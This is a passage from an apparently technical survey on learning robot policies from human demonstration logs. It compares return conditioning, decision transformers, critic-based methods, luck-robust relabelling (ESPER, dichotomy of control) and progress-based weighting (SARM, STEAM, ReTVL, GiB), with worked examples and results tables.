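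μ(a₁|s₁) × μ(a₂|s₂) × … × μ(a_H|s_H) / P(target | s₁)

if the sequence earns the target, and zero otherwise. In other words, the policy reproduces the operators' attempts that earned the target, in their original proportions, and nothing else. If the target is the best return possible from each start, the policy is optimal.

In a log of human attempts, α is the share that achieved the score the user asks for, and ε covers everything that can vary after the operator has acted, such as a cup that slips in one attempt and holds in the next. A surprise can come at any of H steps and reduce the total reward by up to H, which gives the factor of H². Because of the division by α, the same surprises do more harm when few attempts achieved the target.

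The theorem's limit is far too loose to use directly. With 200 steps and a target that a tenth of the attempts reached, the limit is 480,000ε. No shortfall can exceed 200, so the limit is informative only if surprises are rarer than one in 2,400 actions. If the grip in the cup log is the only step, then α = 0.78 and ε = 0.5, since an edge grip succeeds half the time. The limit is then 1.64 on a return that cannot exceed 1, while the true shortfall is 0.177. The theorem is more useful as a warning against combining rare targets with unpredictable results. Much of the published evidence comes from tasks with little unpredictability, as *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) points out.

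### Good parts of different attempts

Like filtering, return conditioning generally can't join the good start of one attempt to the good finish of another, which researchers call stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a two-step example. In some recordings, the demonstrators begin at A and choose between two moves at random. One move leads to a junction C, but everyone who reaches C from A takes the wrong turn and scores 0. In other recordings, the demonstrators begin at B, pass through C, take the right turn and score 1.

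The log contains all the information needed to get from A to the reward. But nobody who started at A scored 1, so the log has no examples for a target of 1 there. A target of 0 has examples, but it leads the policy to take the wrong turn at C. To reach the reward, the user would have to set the target to 0 at A and switch it to 1 at C. This breaks the consistency rule, and the policy would still reach C only half the time. A decision transformer can do even worse because its input includes the route so far, and nobody who reached C from A took the correct turn. A critic avoids this problem because it learns from the second group that C is worth 1, and therefore that moving from A to C is worthwhile.

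In practice a network might generalise to combinations it has not seen. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point moving around a walled arena. Some recordings ran from the start to the top, and others ran from the left side towards the goal. To reach the goal from the start, the point had to follow the first kind part of the way and then switch to the second. RvS did almost as well as the methods with critics, but the decision transformer failed completely. When they added recordings that left the start in an unhelpful direction, RvS failed too. It had succeeded earlier by following the most common recorded movement, which happened to be the right one.

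The same limitation underlies the example in which useful returns become exponentially rare as a task gets longer. After the right first move in that task, each reward of 1 requires an action that the demonstrator takes 10% of the time. After the wrong first move, each reward is only 0.5, but the demonstrator takes the required action 50% of the time. A total of 3 takes three of the rare actions (0.1³ = 0.001) or six of the common ones (0.5⁶ = 0.016). Both first moves are equally frequent in the log, so a policy asked for 3 makes the wrong one about 94% of the time. Only a total of more than half the number of steps indicates the right first move, because such a total is impossible after the wrong one. Hardly any attempts reach it.

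People who know a task are seldom that bad at it, but this problem can still arise in human logs when the task gives partial credit. If a poor opening makes it easy to collect half the points, asking for a middling score will favour the poor opening.

### Choosing the target

With a success label, the return to ask for is simply 1. Choosing a target is harder with a graded score, because the same score can be routine from one start and impossible from another. In the earlier log of fumbled and clean attempts, for example, a reward of −1 per step gives clean attempts −100 from the front of the table and −200 from the back, while attempts with one fumble get −150 and −250.

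| Target | From the front | From the back |
|---|---|---|
| −100 everywhere | Clean grip | No recorded example |
| −200 everywhere | No recorded example | Clean grip |
| −100 at the front, −200 at the back | Clean grip | Clean grip |

This illustrates the theorem's return coverage condition, which requires examples of the target return from every starting state. A single target fails at one end of the table or the other, even though −200 is well within the range of returns in the full log.

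The policy may also fail to follow targets that fall between the returns common in its training data. Chen and colleagues found that achieved returns rose with the target on every task they plotted and matched it almost perfectly on some. But when Emmons and colleagues used a log that mixed a mediocre program with an expert, a target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced 105. The policy could copy either program but nothing in between. A policy trained on a log from two groups of operators with very different skill might behave the same way, so raising the target a little could change the robot's behaviour a lot or not at all.

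Real logs rarely repeat the same start exactly, so a designer has to estimate a good target for starts that nobody recorded. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, train a second network to predict the highest return that recorded attempts achieved from a given state. They use its prediction as the target at every step, not just at the start, and drop the consistency rule. In the junction example, this gives a target of 0 at A and 1 at C, so the policy takes the right turn whenever it gets to C. They prove that in deterministic tasks this method does at least as well as any consistent target.

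The second network must learn the top of the range of returns that attempts actually achieved. Liu and colleagues recommend fitting a high quantile, the value that a chosen share of returns do not exceed. The expectile from the last section is a poor choice here because it can be a return that no attempt had. For the cup log's returns of 0 and 1, the 0.9 quantile is 1 but the 0.9 expectile is 0.97. The rarer the good attempts are, the higher the quantile has to be. In a small maze where 10% of the recordings led to the goal, a setting of 0.95 worked and 0.85 did not. When only 1% led there, 0.99 worked and 0.90 did not.

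On nine D4RL logs, RvS averaged 54.5, 58.2 and 55.9 with target returns fixed at 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from random to expert performance. With predicted targets, it averaged 66.9. Emmons and colleagues had averaged 71.7 on logs with the same names by tuning the target for each log, so the main benefit of prediction is avoiding the trial runs that tuning needs. Prediction is risky when results depend on chance, because the highest return from a state may have been luck.

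### Asking for more than anyone achieved

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a target return far above those in the data requires the policy to extrapolate, since training doesn't constrain what it does there. This occasionally works. In the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues' model beat the best recorded episode when they asked for a higher return.

Nguyen and colleagues tested such targets systematically. RvS performed better as they raised the target to about the highest return in the log, but above that its performance often collapsed, especially on logs with few good attempts. The decision transformer's performance mostly held steady. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that its attention mechanism could ignore a return token unlike any in training, whereas RvS receives the return and the state as one input and can't separate them. To check, they merged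 the return and the state into one token in the transformer, and its performance then also collapsed at targets beyond the data.

Their remedy, *conservative* and *weighted* at once, goes by the name ConserWeightive behavioural cloning (CWBC). The first part is the sampling scheme described earlier, which draws high-return trajectories more often. The second part prepares the policy for excessive targets. It takes the trajectories in the top 5% by return, raises their return labels by a random amount so that they match or exceed the best in the log, and adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions:

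penalty = average of (a_t − π_θ(s_t, raised return))²

When given an impossibly high target return, a policy trained this way imitates the best behaviour in its training data. Reweighting alone improved results at high targets but did not stop performance from collapsing.

With an expert's return as the target for all nine logs, the changes were as follows:

| Method | Without CWBC | With CWBC |
|---|---|---|
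| RvS, average | 64.6 | 76.5 |
| Decision transformer, average | 66.7 | 71.9 |
| RvS, worst log | −0.4 | 40.4 |

The choice of target return matters a lot on the worst log. Emmons and colleagues scored 38.0 there with the same kind of network and a target tuned to the data, so most of CWBC's gain on that log comes from undoing the harm of a target set too high. Two methods with critics still did better on average, CQL at 80.6 and implicit Q-learning at 77.0.

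Capping the target at the best recorded return is simpler, but it does not always work best. Nguyen and colleagues tried different targets on three walking-robot logs, and RvS did best at the maximum recorded return on two logs and at 80% of it on the third. For human data, a sensible first target is a return that several people achieved from a similar start, followed by a few test runs at lower and higher targets.

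### Human recordings and mazes

Brandfonbrener and colleagues got the most encouraging result on human data, using 25 recordings of people making a simulated five-fingered hand turn a pen. They compared two forms each of cloning, critic-based learning and return conditioning, and return conditioning did better than cloning. TD3+BC, which combines a critic with a cloning penalty, was highly unstable. Implicit Q-learning was steadier and performed about as well as return conditioning overall, though the decision transformer beat it.

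They attribute this to the data. The recordings were good but not perfect, and the task gives a reward at every step, so returns could be used to tell better attempts from worse ones. But 25 recordings cover too few situations for a critic to learn reliable values. With 5,000 expert attempts at the same task, the critics did better. The evidence is thin because it rests on three training runs per method and on the best of several settings, which the researchers chose by running the policies.

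In the larger AntMaze tasks, return conditioning failed. These logs come from programs whose routes often miss the goal, so a good policy has to piece routes together. Emmons and colleagues give averages for these mazes and for the human Kitchen recordings, including a version of RvS that receives the desired end state instead of a return:

| Logs | Plain cloning | Filtered BC | Decision transformer | RvS with return | RvS with end state |
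|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 16.7 | 41.4 | 19.8 | 25.6 | 53.5 |
| Kitchen (human) | 51.5 | 36.7 | – | 1.0 | 54.0 |

The need for stitching does not fully explain the poor maze results. Because the label is only success or failure, return conditioning should match filtered BC given enough data, but it does much worse. The networks evidently did not learn to use the return input properly. The choice of target was not the problem, since Liu and colleagues tried three target returns on one medium-sized maze and got 0.1% success with each. Their predicted targets raised that to only 0.4%.

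The Kitchen score of 1.0 is a bad sign for human data in particular. It may be partly due to the target Emmons and colleagues chose, since they asked for 110 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. They suggest that an end state helps the network generalise because it contains spatial information, but using one requires the designer to know what the finished task looks like. That is usually possible for a kitchen but not for a task with many acceptable results.

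Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, ran the largest comparison on human recordings. They used the robomimic data and averaged success rates over three tasks:

| Operators | Recordings per task | Decision transformer | CQL | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proficient | 200 | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |
| Better | 100 | 53.5 | 36.5 | 80.2 |
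| Okay | 100 | 54.2 | 29.8 | 65.1 |
| Worse | 100 | 52.4 | 5.8 | 59.5 |
| All six | 300 | 72.2 | 26.5 | 79.6 |

Plain cloning won every time. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the recordings are good enough to imitate and too few for a transformer. A simpler reason is that every recording succeeds and earns its reward only at the end, so the return-to-go is the same throughout the log and could not help. The decision transformer was in effect doing plain cloning with a network that needs more data. A reward for speed would have let it distinguish careful attempts from fumbled ones, but the comparison rewarded only success.

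When Bhargava and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of data with random actions, the decision transformer lost less than 10% of its performance. Cloning lost more, and the decision transformer overtook it. Random movements are much easier to tell from skilled ones than a practised operator's slips are, and a success filter might have removed many of the random movements with less effort.

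## High outcomes that came from luck

Filtering and return conditioning both imitate some poor actions that happened to work, but the resulting policy can't copy the luck.

### A safe action and a gamble

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show how severe this problem can be, using a choice between two actions. The safe action always gives a return of 0.9, while the gamble gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. If demonstrators choose each action half the time, 1,000 attempts would produce about 500 returns of 0.9, 50 of 1 and 450 of 0.

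Every attempt with a return of 1 was a gamble, so the Bayes formula for a target of 1 gives

π(safe) = 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0

π(gamble) = 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1

The policy always gambles and earns 0.1 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demonstrators. Cloning the top 5% of attempts produces the same policy. The formula ignores how much reward an action brought when it missed the target.

Conditioning on a target return of 0.9 solves the problem here. A looser filter that keeps the top 550 attempts also works, because the safe action makes up 91% of them. Advantage weighting with a good critic would also favor the safe action, whose advantage is +0.4, over the gamble, whose advantage is −0.4.

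*Skill or Luck?* (2024) uses advantages to split a return into a part that the agent caused and a part outside its control. For a successful edge grip in the original cup log, the split is

1 = 0.78 (the average) − 0.28 (the grip) + 0.50 (everything after the grip)

The last term includes the operator's later actions as well as luck. A label of 1 for the whole attempt hides the −0.28.

### When no target helps

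In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, two actions each give a return of either 1 or 0. The good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1, but the demonstrators choose the good one only 10% of the time. As a result, 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all attempts use the good action and return 1, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% use the bad action and return 1. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Conditioning on 0, the only other return in the data, reduces the good action's share to 1.2%.

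This failure is much milder. The demonstrators earned only 0.18, so conditioning on success still helps a lot, as Russo's guarantee for success labels implies. A second round with new attempts would raise the good action's share to 90%.

### Why more data does not help

*You Can't Count on Luck* demonstrates the problem with a small gambling task. A player picks one of three actions, each equally common in the log. One always pays 1, and the other two sometimes pay off but lose on average. One of these gambles pays 1 half the time and averages −2.5. A third of the attempts that earned exactly 1 therefore used this gamble, and a policy that copies them earns

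1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17

In the selected attempts, a gamble pays off every time because the selection removed the losses. More data would only make estimates from these attempts more precise. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, increasing the training data from 5% of the log to all 5 million steps did not improve return conditioning.

The paper also proves when a policy can reliably reach its target. The policy needs a memory of the attempt so far and unlimited training data, and its label must satisfy

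P(next state | history, label) = P(next state | history),

where the history includes the latest action. In other words, the label must not help predict what the environment will do next. A return fails this test in the gambling task, since knowing that an attempt earned 1 reveals that the gamble is about to pay off.

### ESPER: averaging over similar behaviour

The paper's method, ESPER, replaces each attempt's return with an average over attempts in which the player behaved similarly:

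1. A network sorts the attempts into clusters.
2. A second network predicts the average return of each cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average, as in ordinary return conditioning.

The first step, clustering, is the difficult one. Training rewards clusters that help predict the player's actions and penalises clusters that help another network predict the environment's next state. The clusters should therefore distinguish between behaviours but not between good and bad luck.

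In the cup log, an ideal clustering would put all the firm grips in one cluster, with an average return of 0.9, and all the edge grips in another, with an average of 0.5. A policy conditioned on 0.9 would then always grip firmly, whereas return conditioning with a target of 1 does so only 80.8% of the time.

The paper compares average returns on three tasks, where the best possible average is 1:

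| Task | Decision transformer, ordinary returns | CQL | Decision transformer, ESPER averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the paper's Connect Four experiment, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games come from a strong player and half from one who always plays in that column, which wins only if the opponent fails to block. Both kinds of win earn the same return. The paper is inconsistent about how much this hurts return conditioning. Its text gives a maximum score of 0.2, but it also reports 0.24 for a simpler network.

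When nothing is random, ESPER can put each attempt in its own cluster, which makes it the same as ordinary return conditioning. On nine D4RL logs of simulated robots, ESPER scored 64.2 on average, compared with 62.7 for the decision transformer.

The method needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, and its results can vary with the training settings and the clusters it finds. The three logs in the table had 100,000 to 5 million steps. A few hundred camera recordings of people may be too few to learn which cups were going to slip.

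### Dichotomy of control

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, apply the same principle differently. A network compresses what happens later in each attempt into a code, z, and the policy learns to predict actions from the history and z. Training pushes two quantities towards zero:

MI(r_t ; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0

MI(s_(t+1) ; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0

Mutual information (MI) measures how much one variable reveals about another. The code can describe what the player is going to do, but it must not reveal anything about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action already reveal.

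At run time, the method samples many codes, uses another network to estimate the average return for each, and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's average return will match the prediction. The proof assumes that training is perfect and that rewards and state changes follow the same probabilities in the log as at run time.

Unlike in ESPER, the constraint covers random rewards as well as random state changes, and the policy receives the code itself instead of an average return. If passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right both succeed 90% of the time, ESPER gives both routes the same label, so its policy might start left and then steer right. Separate codes can distinguish the two routes. Yang and colleagues also found an error in an early version of ESPER's proof, so the corrected version requires a policy with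 memory.

In the example in which no target helps, with 1,000 recorded choices, return conditioning and filtering favored neither action, while dichotomy of control came close to the best possible result. Another test used FrozenLake, a small grid world where the player slips sideways at random. When random actions replaced 30% of a trained player's moves in the log, dichotomy of control and the decision transformer performed about equally well. At 70%, the decision transformer did little better than plain cloning, while dichotomy of control still learned a reasonable policy. Dichotomy of control may therefore add little over the decision transformer when the demonstrators are mostly competent.

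### How high to set a threshold

A simpler precaution is to lower the threshold for success. Russo works out when a threshold helps by comparing it with a different way of labelling attempts. This method scales all returns to between 0 and 1, then labels each attempt a success with a probability equal to its scaled return, so a return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of counting as a success. An action's success rate then equals its average scaled return, and Russo's guarantee for success conditioning applies.

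When the choice is between the safe action and the gamble, faithful labels raise the safe action's share from 50% to 90%. The resulting policy earns 0.82 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demonstrators and 0.1 for a policy with a target of 1. In practice, the random draw isn't necessary, because weighting each attempt by its scaled return gives the same average training loss with less noise.

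A threshold gives a different improvement, and Russo's formula for a single state compares the two:

(gain with threshold) / (gain with faithful labels) = √(Ĩ/I) × Corr(A, Ã)

With faithful labels, A is the advantage and I is the action-influence. Ã and Ĩ are the same quantities when success means passing the threshold. The square root measures discrimination, which is how sharply the threshold separates actions relative to faithful labels. The correlation measures alignment, which is whether actions that often pass the threshold also have a high average return.

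For the safe action and the gamble, the formula gives:

| Threshold | Discrimination | Alignment | Gain over the demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful labels | 1 | 1 | +0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1 | +0.33 |
| 0.95 | 1.25 | −1 | −0.40 |

The threshold of 0.95 separates the two actions most sharply, but in the wrong direction.

Russo also analyses a bandit with 100 arms, pulled equally often in the log. Ninety-nine arms average 0.5, with most of their payouts near 0 or 1. The remaining arm is reliable, averaging 0.9 with payouts clustered around that value. Its share of the new policy's pulls depends on the threshold (the figures follow from the payout distributions that Russo specifies):

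| Labelling | Share of the reliable arm | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| None (the log) | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful labels | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Threshold 0.50 | 2.0% | 0.508 |
| Threshold 0.84 | 3.1% | 0.512 |
| Threshold 0.97 | 0.9% | 0.504 |
| Threshold 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

Any threshold from about 0.41 to 0.945 beats faithful labels. Above about 0.97, the volatile arms pass so much more often than the reliable one that the policy does worse than the log. The best threshold is close to the point where this starts, and someone with only a human log wouldn't know where that point is.

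Faithful labels avoid this risk but change the policy very little, and the scaling can weaken their effect further. Suppose a clean attempt takes 100 steps, a fumbled one takes 150, and the slowest recording in the log, which sets the bottom of the scale, takes 1,000. The scaled returns are then 0.90 for the clean attempt and 0.85 for the fumbled one. If clean and fumbled attempts were equally common, faithful labels would raise the share of clean ones only from 50% to 51.4%.

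### Luck in recordings of people

People take more risks when they are in a hurry. Suppose a new log records 1,000 attempts to shelve a cup. In 900, the operator carries the cup carefully and always succeeds, in about 100 steps. In the other 100, the operator swings the arm across quickly. Thirty of these cups reach the shelf in 40 steps, and 70 fall.

| Attempts cloned | Share of swings | Robot's success rate |
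|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10% | 93% |
| All 930 successes | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| Fastest 100 successes | 30% | 79% |
| Fastest 30 successes | 100% | 30% |

Filtering by the success label removes most of the swings, but ranking the successes by time then favors the swings that remain. A harsher penalty for dropping the cup would not change this ranking, because the 30 lucky swings never incurred it. But it would lower the value that a critic assigns to swinging if the critic averages over all 100 swings.

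In games, the luck can come from an opponent's blunder. Averaging returns solves this only if the policy will face opponents like those in the log. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques et al., 2024) gives an example in which one opening move has the higher average return against the random opponent in the log but earns 0 against a perfect one, while the other move guarantees at least 1. Both ordinary returns and averages like ESPER's can lead to the wrong choice.

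Their method relabels each move with the return the player would get if the opponent made the strongest reply in the log and the player then continued as well as possible. The method can't protect against a strong reply that no recorded opponent made. It also works better when outcomes depend on an opponent than when they depend on accidents. Both grips in the original cup log sometimes fail, so a strict worst-case label would give both a value of 0.

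Unrecorded help is harder to correct. If a colleague out of the camera's view steadies the cup whenever it starts to slip, an edge grip might succeed 90% of the time in the log but 50% when the robot works alone. The recordings would then show no difference between the two grips. A better critic, ESPER and dichotomy of control would all learn the wrong success rate, because the robot will work without that help. Operators should note any help when it happens, so that the designer can leave out those attempts or mark where the help began.

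### Signs of luck

The clearest sign of this problem is that the policy's return falls far below its target, which can be checked by running the policy at several targets. In the example of the safe action and the gamble, the policy gets 0.9 when the target is 0.9, but only 0.1 on average when the target is 1. If the shortfall appears at a return that the log contains, luck is a more likely explanation than a lack of examples.

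A policy can also fall short of its target return because it had too little training data or because the task requires combining parts of different attempts. If too little data were the cause, more recordings should narrow the gap, but they did not in the game 2048. A shortfall also doesn't prove that the policy chose badly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that if the only available action gives a return of 1 a tenth of the time, a policy with a target of 1 will fall short the rest of the time, even though it had no alternative.

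Another sign is that the same action, repeated from the same start, gives very different results. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measures this for language-model agents that use software tools in a simulator. The simulator can replay a schedule of random faults, so each agent attempts a task eight times under each of eight schedules. The "luck share" is the fraction of the variance in reward that the schedules explain:

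λ = σ²_env / (σ²_env + σ²_pol)

Here σ²_env is the variance between the schedules' average rewards, and σ²_pol is the average variance within a schedule. Besides skill, the second term includes how well the agent happens to handle a particular fault. With only eight schedules and eight runs, the estimate averages about 0.03 even when the schedules have no effect.

A designer cannot replay the chance events in a recorded human attempt, but can compare attempts that used the same action. In the original cup log, the variance of the outcome is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172, and the choice of grip explains 0.034 of it, or about 20%. The other 80% is variation among attempts with the same grip, caused by chance and by what the operators did next, so a single success is weak evidence about the grip.

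Before training on a small set of top-scoring attempts, a designer can check how other recordings of the same actions ended. If there are none, the robot can repeat the actions itself. A gamble that works 10% of the time has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding three times in a row.

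## Locating mistakes inside demonstrations that succeeded

Suppose that one successful recording in the cup log runs for 100 steps and includes both a mistake and a recovery:

| Steps | What the operator does | Worth copying? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Reaches for the cup | Yes |
| 31–40 | Catches the edge and knocks the cup over | No |
| 41–60 | Pulls back and sets the cup upright | Yes |
| 61–100 | Grips firmly, lifts and places the cup | Yes |

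A success filter keeps the whole recording, including the mistake. Deleting the recording would also remove 90 good steps, including the 20 that show how to recover. A critic could distinguish the mistake from the good steps only if it had data from many similar attempts, including some failures. Several recent methods use other evidence, such as how the scene changes over time, what most operators do, or what happens when a robot tries the same thing.

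### Progress through the stages of a task

One substitute for a critic is a progress score that rises from 0 to 1 as the task advances. If the score is based on elapsed time, it rises by 0.10 over steps 31–40, when the demonstrator knocks the cup over, just as it does over any other ten steps. The same situation can also get different scores in different recordings. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SARM* that a fully flattened T-shirt can score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 in recordings of people folding shirts by teleoperation.

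SARM ties progress to the stages of the task. Annotators mark where each stage starts and ends. The average share of time that stage k takes across the recordings, α_k, becomes its share of the progress. A step t in a stage that runs from s_k to e_k then scores

α_1 + … + α_(k−1) + α_k × (t − s_k) / (e_k − s_k).

If getting a firm grip takes 40% of an average attempt, the score is 0.40 once the grip is secure, however long that took. If the grip is secure at step 70 of the cup recording, the score rises evenly until then, by about 0.057 every ten steps, even while the cup is falling over. These labels show that the whole stage was slow, but not where the mistake happened.

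Chen and colleagues also train the network on clips with some frames rewound, to teach it what lost progress looks like. Without these clips, it rated failing robots too highly. They left out recordings in which annotators marked a serious mistake, such as hitting the table hard, so the network learned about setbacks mainly from rewound video.

The network then scores all the recordings. The change in progress over a short chunk of actions, r, determines how much that chunk counts in the cloning loss. The weight is 0 if r is negative and 1 if r exceeds a chosen threshold. In between, it is

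(r − (μ − 2σ)) / 4σ,

capped at 0 and 1, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r. With μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.01, a chunk with average progress gets a weight of 0.5, one with half the average gets 0.25, and one with no progress gets 0.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 200 hours of T-shirt folding, including the operators' hesitations and mistakes. The table compares it with plain cloning and with weights from ReWiND, an earlier progress model based on elapsed time.

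| Training data | Success from a flattened shirt | Success from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, equal weights | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| The 20 hours of attempts under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All 200 hours, ReWiND weights | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All 200 hours, SARM weights | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Filtering by speed helped with the easier task but not the harder one. With 12 trials per result, the gap between 10 and 7 successes could be chance, but the gap between 8 and 0 is too large to be chance. These results measure the robot's success, so they don't directly show how many of the low-weight chunks were mistakes.

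### Progress from the order of frames

Marking stages takes work for each new task. *SARM2* (2026) tries to avoid this by sorting movements into 22 classes that many tasks share. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *STEAM*, use no annotation at all. Their networks look at two frames from an expert recording and predict how far apart they are, which the recording itself reveals:

1. Take pairs of frames from expert recordings, in either order. A reversed pair has a negative gap and stands in for lost progress.
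2. Multiply the gap by the length of the longest expert recording and divide by the length of this one.
3. Train three networks to predict the scaled gap.
4. For each frame in the log, predict the scaled gap to the frame 32 steps (1.6 seconds) later and subtract 32.
5. Keep the lowest of the three results as the frame's score.

If the longest expert recording has 600 steps and another has 400, a gap of 32 steps in the shorter one counts as 48 steps of the slowest expert's work. The score is 16, the number of steps gained on the slowest expert. If the scene changes during a 32-step fumble only as much as it does in 5 steps of the slowest expert's work, the score is −27. Liu and colleagues show that the score estimates an advantage over 32 steps, if each step has a reward of −1 and the slowest expert is the baseline.

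The score picks up some natural slips in human recordings. When an expert missed a grasp while passing a bag of chips from one robot arm to the other, the score dropped, then rose again after the expert retried. It also fell sharply while an expert clearing a table paused for seven seconds, although a pause is not necessarily a mistake.

These are single examples. The systematic test used 20 episodes in which an operator took over from a robot that was about to fail. The model scored a frame from after the takeover higher than one from before it 78.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 65.1% for the best of four other models.

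Liu and colleagues used the scores to train policies on a mixture of human demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts. Success averaged 83.5% over four two-armed tasks, compared with 58.8% for the best alternative. On towel folding, taking the lowest score from three networks raised success to 92.3%, from 72.7% with a single network.

One weakness is that the method always labels the lowest-scoring 20% of expert frames as not good, even if the experts made no mistakes. On a short pick-and-place task with 50 clean demonstrations, applying the method to the expert data alone did slightly worse than plain cloning, which succeeded 63.8% of the time.

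### When moving backwards is right

Progress models trained on reversed or rewound video can score a recovery as a setback. Pulling the gripper back from a fallen cup looks much like a video of reaching for it played backward. If the score drops during steps 41–50 of the cup recording, those steps get a weight of zero, and the robot gets less training in how to recover. Attempts without mistakes can also need backward steps, such as moving one arm out of the other's way or putting an object down to grip it differently.

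STEAM shows signs of this problem. While a robot retried the last fold of a towel, two of the three networks scored the retry as lost progress and the third still gave it a high score. Liu and colleagues count the high score as an error and correct it by taking the minimum of the three scores. But a retry usually includes correct actions, and a low score makes the policy less likely to copy those too.

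*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReTVL, a method that uses the retries as training labels. An annotator marks when the operator starts to correct a mistake, which is step 41 in the cup recording. A value network learns to predict values that fall in the 2.4 seconds before the mark and rise in the 2.4 seconds after it, so pulling back from the fallen cup counts as an improvement.

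Training compares pairs of moments near the mark. If V₊ is the network's value for the moment that should score higher and V₋ its value for the other, the loss is

w × log(1 + exp(−(V₊ − V₋) / 0.1)),

where w shrinks with distance from the mark. The loss is 0.31w if the better moment scores 0.1 higher and 1.31w if it scores 0.1 lower. Away from retries, successful recordings still use elapsed time as the target.

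Marking one moment is quick and fairly reliable. It took about 43 seconds per recording, and three annotators' marks differed by 0.19 seconds on average. The annotators differed more on when the trouble began (0.51 seconds) and when the recovery ended (0.66 seconds), so Qin and colleagues did not train on those times.

For each of four real-robot tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a towel, the network was trained on 30 annotated recordings and tested on 20 others. Every model compared gave a higher value after a retry than at the retry itself in at least 83% of cases, but any steadily rising score would do the same. Detecting that things have got worse is harder. ReTVL gave a higher value before the retry than at it in 74% of cases, and the other models did so in at most 33%. Training on an elapsed-time target with a dip added, without comparing pairs, reached 49%.

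Qin and colleagues then converted the values into weights with SARM's ramp. The table shows how chunks from the test recordings were weighted. "Recovery" means the chunks that annotators marked as recovering from a mistake.

| Value model | Harmful chunks kept | Average weight of recovery | Chunks of successful attempts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 70% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Robometer | 90% | 0.43 | 9% |
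| Model based on time to success | 74% | 0.44 | 15% |
| ReTVL | 21% | 0.64 | 15% |

TOPReward uses a general vision-language model to judge whether the task is complete, and Robometer is a reward model trained on large robot datasets. The time-based model follows the value network of Amin and colleagues. ReTVL removed far more of the harmful chunks than the time-based model without dropping more of the successful work. Policies trained with ReTVL's weights succeeded in 80% of 80 trials, compared with 62.5% for the time-based weights and 41% for plain cloning.

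For each task, between 18 and 22 of the 30 annotated recordings contain a retry, whereas only 3% of the expert episodes described earlier had errors. Qin and colleagues do not say whether the operators made these mistakes naturally or on purpose. They also left out several kinds of error, including collisions, grasping the wrong object and corrections that did not help. Mistakes that the operator never corrects are also unmarked, so ReTVL has no direct training signal for an edge grip that happens to hold.

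### Departures from what most people do

A mistake may also stand out because most other demonstrators did something else. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, use this difference to discard faulty subtasks and keep the rest of each demonstration, assuming that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones.

GiB first gives each whole demonstration a weight near 0 or 1. Training lowers the weight of demonstrations whose actions, path or final state are inconsistent with the majority. GiB then divides every demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up a mug and closing a drawer. For each subtask it computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features z that a neural network extracts from the good demonstrations. The distance of any moment from normal behaviour is

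d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If good grips are on average 1 cm from the cup's centre, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, an edge grip at 4 cm has a distance of 6. GiB averages the distance over each subtask and drops the subtasks with the highest averages. The designer chooses how many to drop.

For the simulated tasks, Sojib and colleagues recruited five people aged 31 to 61 with no technical or gaming background, and did not tell them to make mistakes. For each task, the researchers mixed 20 or 30 recordings from these novices with 30 or 40 from an expert. On the real robot, where a novice's mistakes could be dangerous, two of the researchers recorded 40 good demonstrations and 20 that imitated common errors.

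| Demonstrations used | Simulation, average of four tasks | Real robot, whole task |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 15% |
| Only those known to be good | 71% | 15% |
| Those that pass GiB's first stage | 71% | 45% |
| All, minus the subtasks that GiB rejects | 73% | 70% |

With natural mistakes, keeping the good subtasks raised success by only 2 points over discarding whole demonstrations. The gain was much larger with imitated mistakes, but the real-robot results are hard to interpret because the first stage, which also discards whole demonstrations, did much better than keeping exactly the good ones. Differences between training runs may therefore explain part of the jump to 70%.

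Unusual behavior can be correct. In one test, 20 demonstrations lifted a pot by its left handle, 20 lifted it by its right handle and 20 contained errors. The first stage rejected only the faulty ones, so it can accept more than one common method. But rare recoveries can still look unusual. In a coffee-making demonstration, the distance peaked when the robot nudged a coffee pod upright, a move that few other recordings showed.

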